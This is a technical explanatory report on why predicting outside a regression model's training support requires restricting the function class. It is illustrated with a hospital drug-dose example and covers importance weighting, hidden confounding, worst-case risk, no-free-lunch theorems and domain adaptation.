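# Predicting outside the training data: why it requires restricting the function class, and what each restriction buys and costs

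## Training support, interventions and worst-case error

Regression is the task of predicting a numerical response from one or more inputs, using examples of both. Most of its theory concerns new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs. Extrapolation is prediction at inputs that this distribution could not have produced, and it requires an assumption about which functions are possible as well as examples.

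Suppose a hospital records the dose X of a drug that each patient took and the size Y of the patient's response. The doses cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and none fall outside it. The true average effect of a dose x is f(x) = 2x, but nobody at the hospital knows this. Someone asks what a dose of 1.5 would do.

The *support* of a distribution is the smallest closed set that holds all of its probability. Equivalently, a point belongs to the support exactly when every open set around it has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). The support of the recorded doses is the interval $[0,1]$. This interval depends on the process that generates doses, not on the sample. Fifty patients' doses leave gaps in the interval, but the fifty-first patient's dose could fall in any of those gaps, while no patient's dose could be 1.5.

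The *function class*, written F, is the set of functions that the learner treats as possible. F might contain only straight lines through zero, all continuous functions, or whatever a particular neural network can represent. A *restriction* is any assumption that shrinks F or the set of models around it. Restrictions can be wrong. If the real response levels off at high doses but F contains only straight lines, some error remains no matter how many patients the hospital records. Statisticians call this error *misspecification bias*.

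With enough data, an ordinary regression method recovers the *regression function*, the mean response among patients who took dose x, written $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x]$. No other function has a smaller expected squared error on patients like the recorded ones. But the conditional mean has a definite value only on the support of the dose distribution. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, therefore call inference about a conditional function interpolation inside the support and extrapolation outside it. To make extrapolation meaningful, they assume a rule that assigns a distribution of Y to every x, including values that never occur. Without further assumptions, the data determine that rule only on the support. Chen and Xia prove a related lemma about averaging a conditional probability, such as the chance of recovery given the dose, over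 a new distribution of doses. If the new support extends beyond the old one, the average is arbitrary.

### Why reweighting the data does not help

Statisticians have a standard remedy for the case where the inputs change but the distribution of Y given X stays the same, a situation they call covariate shift. The remedy is importance weighting, which Kimura and Hino (2024) review in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Each training example counts in proportion to how much more common its input is in the test distribution than in the training distribution:

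$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(X)\,(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

Importance weighting works if the hospital moves from mostly low doses to mostly high ones, as long as they stay between 0 and 1. At a dose of 1.5, the training density is zero, so the weight would require dividing by zero. The software still runs without an error because it computes weights only at training doses, where the ratio is defined, but the equation no longer holds. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted training error equals the test error whenever the training support covers the test support. When it does not, and the loss is always positive, the weighted error is strictly smaller than the true test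 error for every predictor.

The dose example shows how badly weighting can fail. Let training doses be uniform on $[0,1]$, test doses uniform on $[0,2]$, and let the noise in Y have variance σ² at every dose. The weight is then ½ everywhere in the training data. One predictor is the true function, 2x, and another equals 2x up to dose 1 and stays flat at 2 after that. Both have the same weighted error, σ²/2, because they differ only above dose 1, where there are no training data. The true test error is σ² for the first and σ² + 2/3 for the second.

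Fang and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which points of two colours filled four squares, and the training data came from the left two squares only. In one layout importance weighting still produced a good boundary between the colours, but in another it failed completely. They fixed this by adding labelled examples from the missing squares to the training set, which requires having data from those squares. For anyone without such data, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the practical rule that no part of the target population may be completely unseen. Its example is a training set with no women, which no choice of weights can fix.

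### Two other senses of "outside the data"

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "extrapolation" in a different sense. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a prediction as interpolation only if the new input lies in the convex hull of the sample, meaning that it is a weighted average of the inputs already seen. They argue that this almost never happens with more than about 100 input dimensions. For points spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball, a theorem of Bárány and Füredi puts the threshold at $2^{d/2}/d$ samples, which is roughly 11 trillion at d = 100. With far fewer samples, a new point nearly always falls outside the hull. Real images behave similarly. When they used ten randomly chosen features from a pretrained image network, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun found 90% of ImageNet test images inside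 the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with twenty features and 1% with thirty.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that in high dimensions, new draws keep landing outside the hull of the old ones even when the distribution does not change, because nearly all the volume of a body lies close to its boundary. In the ball example, all of those draws are inside the support, so doing well outside the hull does not show that a network can predict outside the support. A point can also be inside the hull but outside the support, as a dose of 1.5 would be if the hospital had given doses only in $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$.

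Balestriero and colleagues (2021) conclude that the convex hull of the training data is a poor guide to how well a model will predict, and that seems right. When searching for a fitted model's best input, some engineers had stayed inside the hull to avoid relying on predictions too far from the data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) draws on the 2021 argument to suggest that this restriction may be too tight.

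The remaining sense is a region where training data are merely sparse. Suppose doctors seldom gave high doses, so that the dose density was 2(1 − x) on $[0,1]$. The chance that a patient's dose falls within 0.01 of the maximum is then one in ten thousand. A million patients would still supply about a hundred such doses, whereas a dose of 1.5 would never appear in a sample of any size. Sparse regions still cause trouble for weighting. If test doses are uniform, the weight in this example is 1/(2(1 − x)), which grows without limit near dose 1, so a few patients can determine the whole fit. The average squared weight is also infinite. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the usual finite-sample guarantees need this average to be finite, and that it often isn't in practice.

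Unbounded weights do not always prevent learning, though. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers uniform training inputs on $[0,1]$ and a test density of −log x. The ratio of test to training density goes to infinity at zero, but slowly enough that all its moments are finite. The paper proves near-optimal convergence for a class of problems that allows such ratios, given some smoothness. Sparse training data therefore affects how fast one learns. Existing terminology blurs the distinction between sparse data and missing support. *Mandoline* (2021), a work on evaluating models after a shift, uses "support shift" for both low training density and mismatched supports.

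### A model of where the doses come from

So far the only thing to change has been the distribution of X. In the hospital there is a second difficulty, which is that the people who got high doses may have differed from those who got low ones. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, set up a model that handles both problems at once:

$$A:=\varepsilon_A,\qquad H:=\varepsilon_H,\qquad X:=g(A)+\xi_X,\qquad Y:=f(X)+\xi_Y,$$

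$$\xi_X=h_2(H,\varepsilon_X),\qquad \xi_Y=h_1(H,\varepsilon_Y).$$

The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side produces the left. The ε terms are independent of one another, and the noises ξ average to zero. H is a *hidden confounder*, an unobserved variable that can affect both noises and so link X to Y other than through f. A is an *exogenous variable*, which the hospital observes, is independent of H, and affects Y only through X. The function f is the *causal function*, the part of the relation between X and Y that stays the same when someone sets X from outside.

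Let A be the dose the ward's protocol recommends and H the severity of the illness, which the doctor sees but does not write down. Both are uniform between 0 and 1. The doctor gives the average of the two, X = (A + H)/2, and sicker patients respond somewhat more, Y = 2X + H − ½. (In the notation above, g(a) = a/2 + ¼.) Among patients who took dose x, the average severity is also x, by symmetry. The regression function is therefore 2x + x − ½ = 3x − ½, which has slope 3, while the causal function has slope 2.

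Data from more patients would not correct this. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, gives two linear models with the same distribution of X and Y but different causal slopes, so we cannot tell which is right from X and Y alone. The protocol's recommendation, A, can help. When A rises from 0 to 1, the mean dose rises by ½ and the mean response by 1. If f is a straight line, its slope must be the rise in response divided by the rise in dose, which is 2. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

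An *intervention* changes how one variable is generated and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If the doctor gives everyone a dose of 2, this intervention on the dose X removes the dependence of dose on severity, so Christiansen and colleagues call it *confounding-removing*. If the doctor instead gives each patient the old dose plus 1, severity still influences the dose through the same noise term, so the intervention is *confounding-preserving*. Christiansen and colleagues call a set of interventions on X *well-behaved* if all of them preserve confounding or at least one removes it.

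An intervention on A works indirectly. If the protocol changes to recommend 2, doses become (2 + H)/2, which is between 1 and 1.5. Predicting this range requires knowing g at 2, but the old protocol never recommended more than 1.

Interventions are *support-reducing* if all the doses they produce stay within the training support, and *support-extending* if some do not. Fixing the recommendation at ½ is support-reducing because it keeps doses between 0.25 and 0.75. The three interventions just described are support-extending. Confounding is a separate problem and can cause errors even within the support. If the doctor gives everyone a dose of 0.9, which is within the support, the regression function predicts a mean response of 2.2, but the actual mean is 1.8. Some authors also use "extrapolation" for going from observed to intervened data. Pfister and Bühlmann call this "causal extrapolation"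 to distinguish it from prediction outside the support.

Christiansen and colleagues use the causal model to generate test distributions. The model must reproduce the training and test distributions correctly, but its other causal implications may be false.

### Worst-case risk

Nobody at the hospital knows which intervention will come. If they knew how likely each one was, they could minimise the average error, as Jakobsen notes. Without that knowledge, a common choice is to guard against the worst. For a set of interventions $\mathcal{I}$, the *worst-case risk* of a function is its largest expected squared error over all the resulting test distributions, and a *minimax solution* is a function in F that makes this as small as possible:

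$$\min_{f_\diamond\in F}\ \sup_{i\in\mathcal I}\ \mathbb{E}_{M(i)}\big[(Y-f_\diamond(X))^2\big],$$

where M(i) is the model M after intervention i. An older approach takes the worst case over all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. The choice of distance matters here, because several popular ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence among them, admit only distributions with the same support and so rule out extrapolation from the start.

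The expected error under any one intervention splits into parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M(i)}[(Y-f_\diamond)^2]=\mathbb{E}_{M(i)}[(f-f_\diamond)^2]+\mathbb{E}[\xi_Y^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}_{M(i)}[\xi_Y(f-f_\diamond)].$$

The middle term is the same for every intervention. The last one is where a function can profit from confounding, and it vanishes once an intervention has removed the confounding. Here are the errors of three predictors in the hospital:

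| Predictor | Nothing changes | Everyone gets dose 2 | Every dose rises by 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (causal function) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 3x − ½ (regression function) | 0.042 | 2.333 | 1.042 | 2.333 |
| 3x − 1½ | 1.042 | 0.333 | 0.042 | 1.042 |

The regression function has half the error of the causal function as long as nothing changes, because the dose helps predict the severity. If every dose rises by 1, the best predictor is a third function, which adjusts for the shift when using the dose to estimate severity. The causal function is not the best in either of those columns, but its error always equals the noise variance, and no function can do better under a confounding-removing intervention. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function is therefore a minimax solution whenever the set contains at least one such intervention.

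If interventions are milder, other functions can have a lower worst-case risk. Anchor regression, a method for linear models, finds the minimax solution when interventions on A stay below a fixed strength. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) still uses this result as a point of reference. The lower risk depends on assuming the right set of interventions. Christiansen and colleagues show that a minimax solution for one set can do worse than the causal function on another, as happens in the third row of the table when doses don't rise as expected.

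### Distribution generalization

The minimax problem refers to the true model, which the hospital does not have. It has, at best, the training distribution of A, X and Y, and many models may produce that same distribution. Christiansen and colleagues therefore define *distribution generalization* as follows. Write $\mathbb{P}_M$ for the training distribution, $\mathcal{M}$ for the class of models under consideration, and $R_{\tilde M}(\phi)$ for the worst-case risk of a function φ over the interventions in $\mathcal{I}$ when $\tilde M$ is the true model. Generalization to $\mathcal{I}$ is possible if for every ε > 0 there is one function $f^*_\varepsilon$ in F such that, for every model $\tilde M$ in $\mathcal{M}$ with $\mathbb{P}_{\tilde M}=\mathbb{P}_M$,

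$$R_{\tilde M}(f^*_\varepsilon)\ \le\ \inf_{\phi\in F}R_{\tilde M}(\phi)+\varepsilon.$$

The order of the quantifiers matters because every model has some near-optimal function of its own, so the condition would always hold if the function could depend on the model. The function must be chosen first and then be near-optimal for every model that fits the training distribution. Its error need not be small, since no function can remove the noise, but it must be close to the lowest error that anyone who knew the model could achieve.

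Suppose the functions in F that agree with the records are 2x, the one that goes flat at dose 1, and everything in between, and the only intervention gives everyone a dose of 2. The mean response is then 4 under 2x and 2 under the function that goes flat. Predicting 3 leaves an excess error of 1 under both, and any other prediction does worse under one of them, so the definition is not met for any ε below 1. (With more functions in F, the excess can grow without limit, and something similar can happen even when f is known to be linear, if the intervention acts on A.) If F contains only straight lines through zero, A fixes the slope at 2, which leaves only one function, and the definition is met for every ε.

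This definition does not depend on sample size. A quantity is *identified* if the training distribution and the assumptions together determine it uniquely, as if data were unlimited. Jakobsen treats estimation from a finite sample as a separate problem that arises only after identification succeeds. Identification fails in the last example because a billion more patients with doses between 0 and 1 would not rule out either function.

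Finite samples can cause a milder form of the same difficulty. If doses followed a normal distribution, their support would be the whole real line, and predicting at any dose would count as interpolation. But a thousand draws from a standard normal distribution seldom include a value beyond 4, so a prediction at 8 would depend on assumptions about F almost as much as if the support ended before 8. Christiansen and colleagues note, when they turn from theory to estimation, that the observed inputs always lie in a bounded region, and that predicting accurately outside it requires a suitable restriction on F even when the support is unbounded.

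## Why data inside the support do not determine the function outside it

Two functions that agreed with all the hospital's records forced an excess error of 1 on any prediction at a dose of 2. The excess was that small only because every function in F lay in the band between those two. Christiansen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4.7 that the excess has no upper limit if F contains every continuous function.

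Suppose that F is the set of all continuous functions and that a well-behaved set of interventions on X produces test inputs in some open region outside the training support. Then for every function $\bar f$ in F and every number c > 0, there is a model $\tilde M$ that has the same training distribution as the true model and in which

$$R_{\tilde M}(\bar f)-\inf_{\phi\in F}R_{\tilde M}(\phi)\ \ge\ c.$$

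R is the worst-case risk, as before, so the left side is the gap in worst-case risk between $\bar f$ and the best function for $\tilde M$. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no function in F satisfies the definition of distribution generalization.

The theorem holds even when there is no confounding and the training distribution identifies f at every point of the support. The hospital could randomly assign doses between 0 and 1 to millions of patients and learn f perfectly on that interval, but it would still learn nothing about f at a dose of 1.5.

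### Building a rival function

The proof starts from an arbitrary predictor $\bar f$ and constructs a model in which it does badly. Choose a region B that lies some distance outside the support and receives a fraction p of the test inputs under one of the interventions. Write σ² for the variance of the noise $\xi_Y$. Then define a rival causal function by

$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{for } x \text{ in the training support},\\ \bar f(x)+\gamma & \text{for } x \text{ in } B,\end{cases}$$

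and join the two pieces continuously across the gap between them. The rest of the model stays as it was, including the way doctors choose doses, the hidden severity and the noise.

The rival equals f wherever training inputs fall, so the rival model produces exactly the same training distribution. The test inputs also have the same distribution under both models, because the interventions set X without reference to f. If the rival model is true, $\bar f$ is too low by γ everywhere in B. Counting only the errors made in B (the symbol $\mathbb 1_B(X)$ is 1 when X is in B and 0 otherwise),

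$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\bar f(X))^2\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\gamma+\xi_Y)^2\,\mathbb 1_B(X)\big]\ \ge\ p\gamma^2-2\gamma\sigma\sqrt p.$$

The last step drops a positive term and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to limit how much of the gap the noise could cancel. Someone who knew the rival model could predict with $\tilde f$ and have an error of σ² under every intervention. The excess error of $\bar f$ is therefore at least pγ² − 2γσ√p − σ². Setting this equal to c and solving gives

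$$\gamma=\frac{\sigma+\sqrt{2\sigma^2+c}}{\sqrt p}.$$

A continuous function can climb as high as we like between the support and B, so a suitable rival exists for every c.

For example, suppose the noise variance is 1 and a new policy gives half the patients doses between 1.4 and 1.6 and the other half doses in the old range. For an excess error of 10, γ must be (1 + √12)/√0.5, or about 6.31. If the hospital predicts with 2x, the rival is 2x up to dose 1, rises steeply until dose 1.4, and then follows 2x + 6.31. At a dose of 1.5, the hospital would predict a mean response of 3, but the actual mean would be 9.31. The bound on the hospital's expected squared error is 19.9 − 8.9 = 11, of which 1 is noise.

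The gap of 8.9 allows for the worst case of confounding, where severity and dose line up in the way that most hides the gap. If the intervention removes the confounding, the cross term vanishes and a gap of √20, about 4.47, is enough for an excess of 10. The gap must be larger if the new dose is rarer. With one patient in a hundred in the new region, γ would have to be about 44.6, and a continuous function with that gap also exists.

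The new region does not have to be open for the argument to hold. If every patient received a dose of exactly 1.5, the new region would be a single point, but a rival that differs from the predictor around that point would have the same effect. In that case p = 1 and γ is about 4.46.

The rival in this proof depends on the predictor, but a predictor can't avoid the error by hedging between rivals fixed in advance. Let one rival equal f + K in B and the other f − K, and suppose the intervention removes confounding. At any point of B, the average of a predictor's squared distances from the two is $(\bar f-f)^2+K^2$, which is at least K². So under at least one of the rivals, the excess error is at least pK². The best hedge is to predict f, halfway between them, which still gives an excess error of pK² under both.

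The function 2x may still be right at 1.5. If the effect is a straight line, a hospital that predicts with a straight line will do well, but it cannot tell from its records alone whether the effect is a straight line.

### Why no estimator can choose between two rivals

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument that doesn't use squared errors or interventions. The argument applies to any question whose answer differs between two models that produce the same distribution of data.

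An estimator is any rule, possibly randomized, that turns the records of n patients into a single answer. The records have the same distribution under the model in which the mean response to a dose of 1.5 is 3 and the rival model in which it is 9.31. An estimator therefore has the same probability $q_1$ of answering 3 under both models, and the same probability $q_2$ of answering 9.31. It cannot give both answers at once, so $q_1+q_2\le 1$, and at least one of the two probabilities is ½ or less. This means every estimator is right at most half the time under at least one of the models. Tossing a coin between the two answers is right exactly half the time under each, so no analysis of the records can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

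The argument holds for any number of patients. Setting some patients aside to test the two functions doesn't help, because their doses also lie between 0 and 1, where the functions agree. Counting any answer within 3 of the truth as right doesn't help either, because no number is within 3 of both 3 and 9.31.

If k models give k different answers, the probabilities of being correct under each model still sum to at most 1, so the guaranteed probability of being correct falls to 1/k. The class of continuous functions contains such models for every k, so no probability above zero can be guaranteed.

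McCormick uses a simulation of Mendel's pea experiments to illustrate the problem. Crossing two hybrid plants gives round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that ignores the parents and assigns shape and colour by two weighted coin flips, with a probability of ¾ for round and ¾ for yellow. No number of offspring from this cross can distinguish the theory from the rule. Their predictions differ when a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled green plant. Mendel's theory then predicts a quarter of each kind, while the coin flips still predict 9:3:3:1.

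McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on simulated offspring of the original cross, then used them to predict the offspring of the new one. The best-fitting networks assigned, on average, nearly half the probability to round yellow offspring. When the training data included labelled examples of the new cross, the average predicted probability of each kind of offspring was within about 0.01 of a quarter. McCormick accepts that bigger data sets can settle such questions if they add new conditions, which in this report's terms means they have a larger support.

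### Smooth rivals

The rival in the numerical example has a steep climb and a corner or two, and it is reasonable to object that real dose-response curves do not look like that. Corners are easy to avoid. Consider the function

$$\varphi(x)=\exp\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{1-u^2}\Big)\ \text{ if } |u|<1,\qquad \varphi(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise},\qquad u=\frac{x-m}{r}.$$

Mathematicians call φ a bump function. It equals 1 at m and 0 at every point at least r away from m. It has derivatives of every order everywhere, including at the edges of the bump, where they are all zero. Adding a multiple of φ to a smooth function gives another smooth function that equals the first outside the bump.

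Suppose that the hospital plans to give everyone a dose of 10, and let the rival be 2x + 4.46φ(x), where the bump φ has m = 10 and r = 9 and so begins exactly where the records end. If the rival is the true function, the straight line 2x has an excess error of at least 10. Yet the rival's slope stays between about 0.9 and 3.1, so the response rises with the dose throughout. Its graph would look like a line with a gentle swell, so it could not be ruled out as jagged.

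A bump of the same height has to be narrower, and therefore steeper, if it is closer to the support. To differ by the same amount at a dose of 1.5 with a bump between 1 and 2, the rival function needs a slope of more than 20 at some point. A slope limit of 20 would exclude that rival, but requiring smoothness would not. No such bump can be analytic, meaning equal to a convergent power series near every point, because an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere.

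McCormick uses bumps to prove a version of the result that can hold even when F is much smaller than the class of all continuous functions. Suppose that the inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, as measurements that move together often do, and that adding a smooth bump to a function in F always gives another function in F. Then for every function in F and every open region off the surface, F contains another function that matches it on the surface but differs from it in that region.

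Ordinary learning methods also extrapolate differently from one another, even when nobody has deliberately constructed a rival function. In another of McCormick's simulations, 22 models (neural networks, random forests and boosted trees) learned from 2,000 examples with 20 inputs, two of which were nearly identical. On new examples of the same kind, their mean squared errors were all between about 0.003 and 0.005. McCormick then varied one of the two similar inputs from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, which produced combinations that almost never occurred in training. The models' predictions diverged widely, although the true effect of that input was linear, with slope 0.1. Strictly, this is a case of sparse data, because every input had a normally distributed random component and the support was therefore the whole space. But with 2,000 examples, the predictions could differ about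 as much as they could in a region with no data.

### Preferring the simpler function

Scientists would choose 2x over 2x plus a bump because it is simpler, and they have often been right to prefer simpler functions. This preference cannot come from the records, since both functions fit them equally well.

Tom Mitchell made the general point in a 1980 technical report on why learning needs bias. He defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense does not imply error or unfairness. Gordon and desJardins started from Mitchell's definition in their 1995 survey of the subject.

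*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses a simple example to show why a learner needs some bias. Bowls of oatmeal differ in temperature, colour and smell, each with two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Of the 256 ways to label the eight kinds as tasty or not, four agree with the six tastings. For each untasted kind, two of those four labellings make it tasty and two do not. A learner that admits every labelling and requires only agreement with the examples therefore has no reason to predict either way. It can make a prediction only if it ruled out some labellings, or ranked them, before the tasting began.

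A preference for simplicity is one way to rank functions that fit the data equally well. McCormick calls simplicity itself an identifying assumption, and asks researchers who rely on it to state how they measure it, which other functions fit the data equally well, and what evidence would count against the function they chose.

The measure matters because simplicity depends on the building blocks. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare sin x with its Taylor polynomial of degree 9,

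$$x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

Between −π and π, the typical difference between the sine and the polynomial is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the size of the sine. Between π and 3π it is about 230. Two people who both prefer the simpler function can still disagree about what happens beyond π, because which function is simpler depends on the terms used to build it. With sines and cosines, the sine takes one term, and matching the polynomial over a long interval takes a great many. With powers of x, the polynomial takes five terms and the sine takes infinitely many.

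Ranking functions without excluding any does not improve the worst-case guarantee. A hospital that chooses 2x because it is the simplest fit has still chosen one particular $\bar f$, so Proposition 4.7 applies. The worst case improves only if the hospital declares the more complicated functions that fit its data impossible and removes them from F. It could instead call them improbable and accept a guarantee that holds on average. Either assumption may well be reasonable, but the hospital would have to defend it with something other than its dose records.

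### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorems

The oatmeal example contains the idea of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert stated in its well-known form in 1996. Whatever an algorithm predicts for the two untasted kinds, it is entirely right under one of the four remaining labellings, entirely wrong under another, and half right under the other two, so its average error on those kinds is ½. This holds for every algorithm, including one that picks whichever method did worst on held-out data. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two vectors indexed by all the possible target functions. Roughly, an algorithm does well to the extent that the functions it favours are the ones that actually occur.

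The 1996 theorem averages over all labellings with equal weight, which critics soon attacked. With equal weights, the label of an untasted bowl is a fair coin toss, whatever anyone has tasted before. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They also reject Wolpert's reply that users of an algorithm must justify some other weighting, because Wolpert never justified equal weights. They keep a weaker claim that needs no weights, namely that every algorithm whose only input is data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

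Proposition 4.7 has the same form as this weaker claim. For every predictor, there is a model in which that predictor does badly and another function, $\tilde f$, does well. The proposition involves no averaging, so the criticism of equal weights does not apply to it.

The reason for failure is different, though, because the no-free-lunch theorems concern inputs that happen to be missing from the sample. Tasting the last two kinds of oatmeal would solve the problem, and a standard textbook version of the theorem applies only when the sample is no larger than half the number of possible inputs. For a continuous input such as a dose, even mild smoothness lets a learner fill the gaps between examples as the sample grows. Outside the support, a larger sample never fills the gap, and smoothness does not help because functions that agree on the support but differ outside it can also be smooth.

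Aguilar and colleagues distinguish the two problems by their remedies. Assuming some regularity, such as smoothness or sparsity, removes the obstacle in the no-free-lunch theorems but doesn't settle the choice between the sine and its polynomial. Data from a strip just beyond π can settle that choice, but under the no-free-lunch theorems the value at each remaining input would still be as unpredictable as a separate coin toss. Wolpert's theorem also needs an enormous family of functions, while two smooth candidates are enough to show that data inside the support do not determine the function outside it.

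Their contrast is right for generic assumptions like smoothness, which keep both candidates, but a more specific assumption can rule one out without data from outside the window. For example, knowing that the function repeats every 2π rules out the polynomial. Aguilar and colleagues accept this, but they count such knowledge as something the data in the window fail to provide. Their example is also limited because the sine and its polynomial differ slightly inside the window, so enough precise data from there would eventually tell them apart. Adding a distant bump to a function avoids this limitation because it does not change the function inside the window at all.

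Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude from the no-free-lunch debate that many standard methods can be justified relative to a model, a set of candidate functions like F that the method takes as input along with the data. For example, given enough data, choosing the function in F with the smallest training error leads to a function nearly as good as the best one in F, provided that F is not too rich. This guarantee applies to new inputs from the training distribution. If F contains two functions that agree on the support but differ outside it, the guarantee gives no basis for choosing between them there. Extrapolation therefore depends more heavily on the choice of F than prediction does in ordinary learning theory.

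### When the learner can see the test inputs

In many applications the learner knows which inputs it will have to predict for. The hospital might have the list of planned doses but not the responses. Learning from labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs is called domain adaptation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied which assumptions make it possible for classification.

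"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" examines three assumptions: that the training and test inputs have similar distributions, that a single classifier in the learner's class has low error on both, and that the distribution of labels given an input is the same in both. The third is covariate shift, which importance weighting also relies on. The paper shows that if either of the first two assumptions is missing, no algorithm without labels from the test distribution is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining two alone.

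Covariate shift is thus a weak assumption on its own. It holds in the hospital if doctors assign doses at random, because the same f then determines the response at every dose, old or new. But this does not tell us the value of f at 1.5, even if we also know that 1.5 is the dose on the list. Proposition 4.7 likewise allows the predictor to depend on full knowledge of future interventions.

Under the similarity assumption, whether the old and new doses count as similar depends on the learner's class. Suppose the class consists of threshold rules, which predict a good response above some dose and a poor one below it. If all the old doses are below 1 and all the new ones are above it, a threshold at 1 separates the two sets completely, so they are as dissimilar as possible. Now suppose instead that the old doses are all even numbers of micrograms between 0 and 1,000 and the new ones are all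 odd numbers in that range. The supports have no point in common, yet no threshold or pair of thresholds can tell the two sets apart to any useful degree, so they count as similar. This similarity alone is not enough for prediction, since every even dose could give a good response and every odd dose a poor one. But if one threshold classifies both sets well, the hospital can find a nearly correct one from the even doses and use it for the odd ones.

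Even when adaptation is possible, it can require a lot of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner made very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, and also assumed that some classifier in a small class makes no errors on the test distribution. The total number of examples required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are usually easier to collect than labelled ones.

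## What changes when the causal function is known to be linear

The true effect in the hospital example is a straight line, 2x. Proposition 4.7 still applied because the learner didn't know the effect was linear.

Suppose now that the hospital knows the causal function is linear, perhaps from the chemistry of the drug, so that F contains only straight lines through zero. The problem then no longer arises when someone sets the doses directly, because the instrument A determines the slope.

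Often, though, a hospital can change doses only indirectly, by rewriting the protocol that doctors respond to. The resulting doses depend on g, the function that gives the average dose for each recommendation. The old protocol never recommended more than 1. If the new one recommends 2, the doctors might keep averaging the recommendation with the severity, which gives a mean dose of 1.25. Or they might distrust such a high number and stay at 0.75, the mean dose they gave when the protocol recommended 1.

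Christiansen and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.9 that generalization is impossible if there is hidden confounding and g can be any continuous function, even when f is known to be linear. If g is also linear, anchor regression can generalize to interventions of limited strength on A.

### A proof with one input

X is the dose and Y is the response, each measured from some usual value, so both can be negative. The model is X = g(A) + ξ_X and Y = bX + ξ_Y, where b is the causal slope. Future interventions set A to fixed values from a bounded set that lies partly outside the training support of A.

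Someone predicts with another slope. Let d be the causal slope minus the slope used, so that the prediction error is dX + ξ_Y. Setting A to a makes the mean of X equal to g(a) and leaves the two noise terms as they were in training. The expected squared error is therefore

$$d^2\big(g(a)^2+\operatorname{var}\xi_X\big)+2d\,\operatorname{cov}(\xi_X,\xi_Y)+\operatorname{var}\xi_Y.$$

Only g(a) depends on the intervention. If G is the largest value of |g(a)| over all interventions, the worst-case risk is the same expression with G² in place of g(a)².

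When there is confounding, the causal slope, d = 0, is never the best choice. The derivative of the risk with respect to d at that point is twice the covariance, which is not zero, so a small step in one direction lowers the risk. But any other slope can do arbitrarily badly, because the risk contains d²G² and the training data put no upper limit on G. For any n, a rival model can keep f and the noise but replace g with a continuous function that equals g on the training support of A and equals n at a new value of A. The training distribution stays the same, but G is at least n.

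For example, let both noise variances be 1 and the covariance 0.5. The worst-case risk is then d²(G² + 1) + d + 1, which is smallest at d = −0.5/(G² + 1). A negative d means the predictor is steeper than the causal line, because the dose is also evidence of severity.

| G | Best d | Risk at best d | Risk of causal slope | Risk at d = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
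| 3 | −0.05 | 0.975 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | −0.005 | 0.998 | 1 | 25.75 |

The last column is 0.75 + 0.25G². The slope that is best when the new protocol leaves the mean dose at zero has 25 times the error of the causal slope when the protocol moves the mean dose by 10. The hospital doesn't know G, so it doesn't know which slope is best.

### Near-optimality is impossible, but bounded error is not

Under Proposition 4.7, every predictor could have an unlimited excess error, but here the causal slope is an exception. Its excess over the optimum is 0.25/(G² + 1), which is at most 0.25, and the hospital can find it by using A as an instrument. However, the hospital cannot get arbitrarily close to the optimum under every model that fits its records. If it cannot rule out G = 0, no slope satisfies the definition of distribution generalization for any ε below 0.25, because the causal slope's excess is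 above ε when G is 0 and every other slope's excess is above ε when G is large enough.

The error stays bounded only if the hospital can identify the causal slope. If A had no influence on the old doses, models with different causal slopes would fit the same records. Any slope the hospital chose would be wrong in some of those models, and its excess error in them would grow without limit as G increased.

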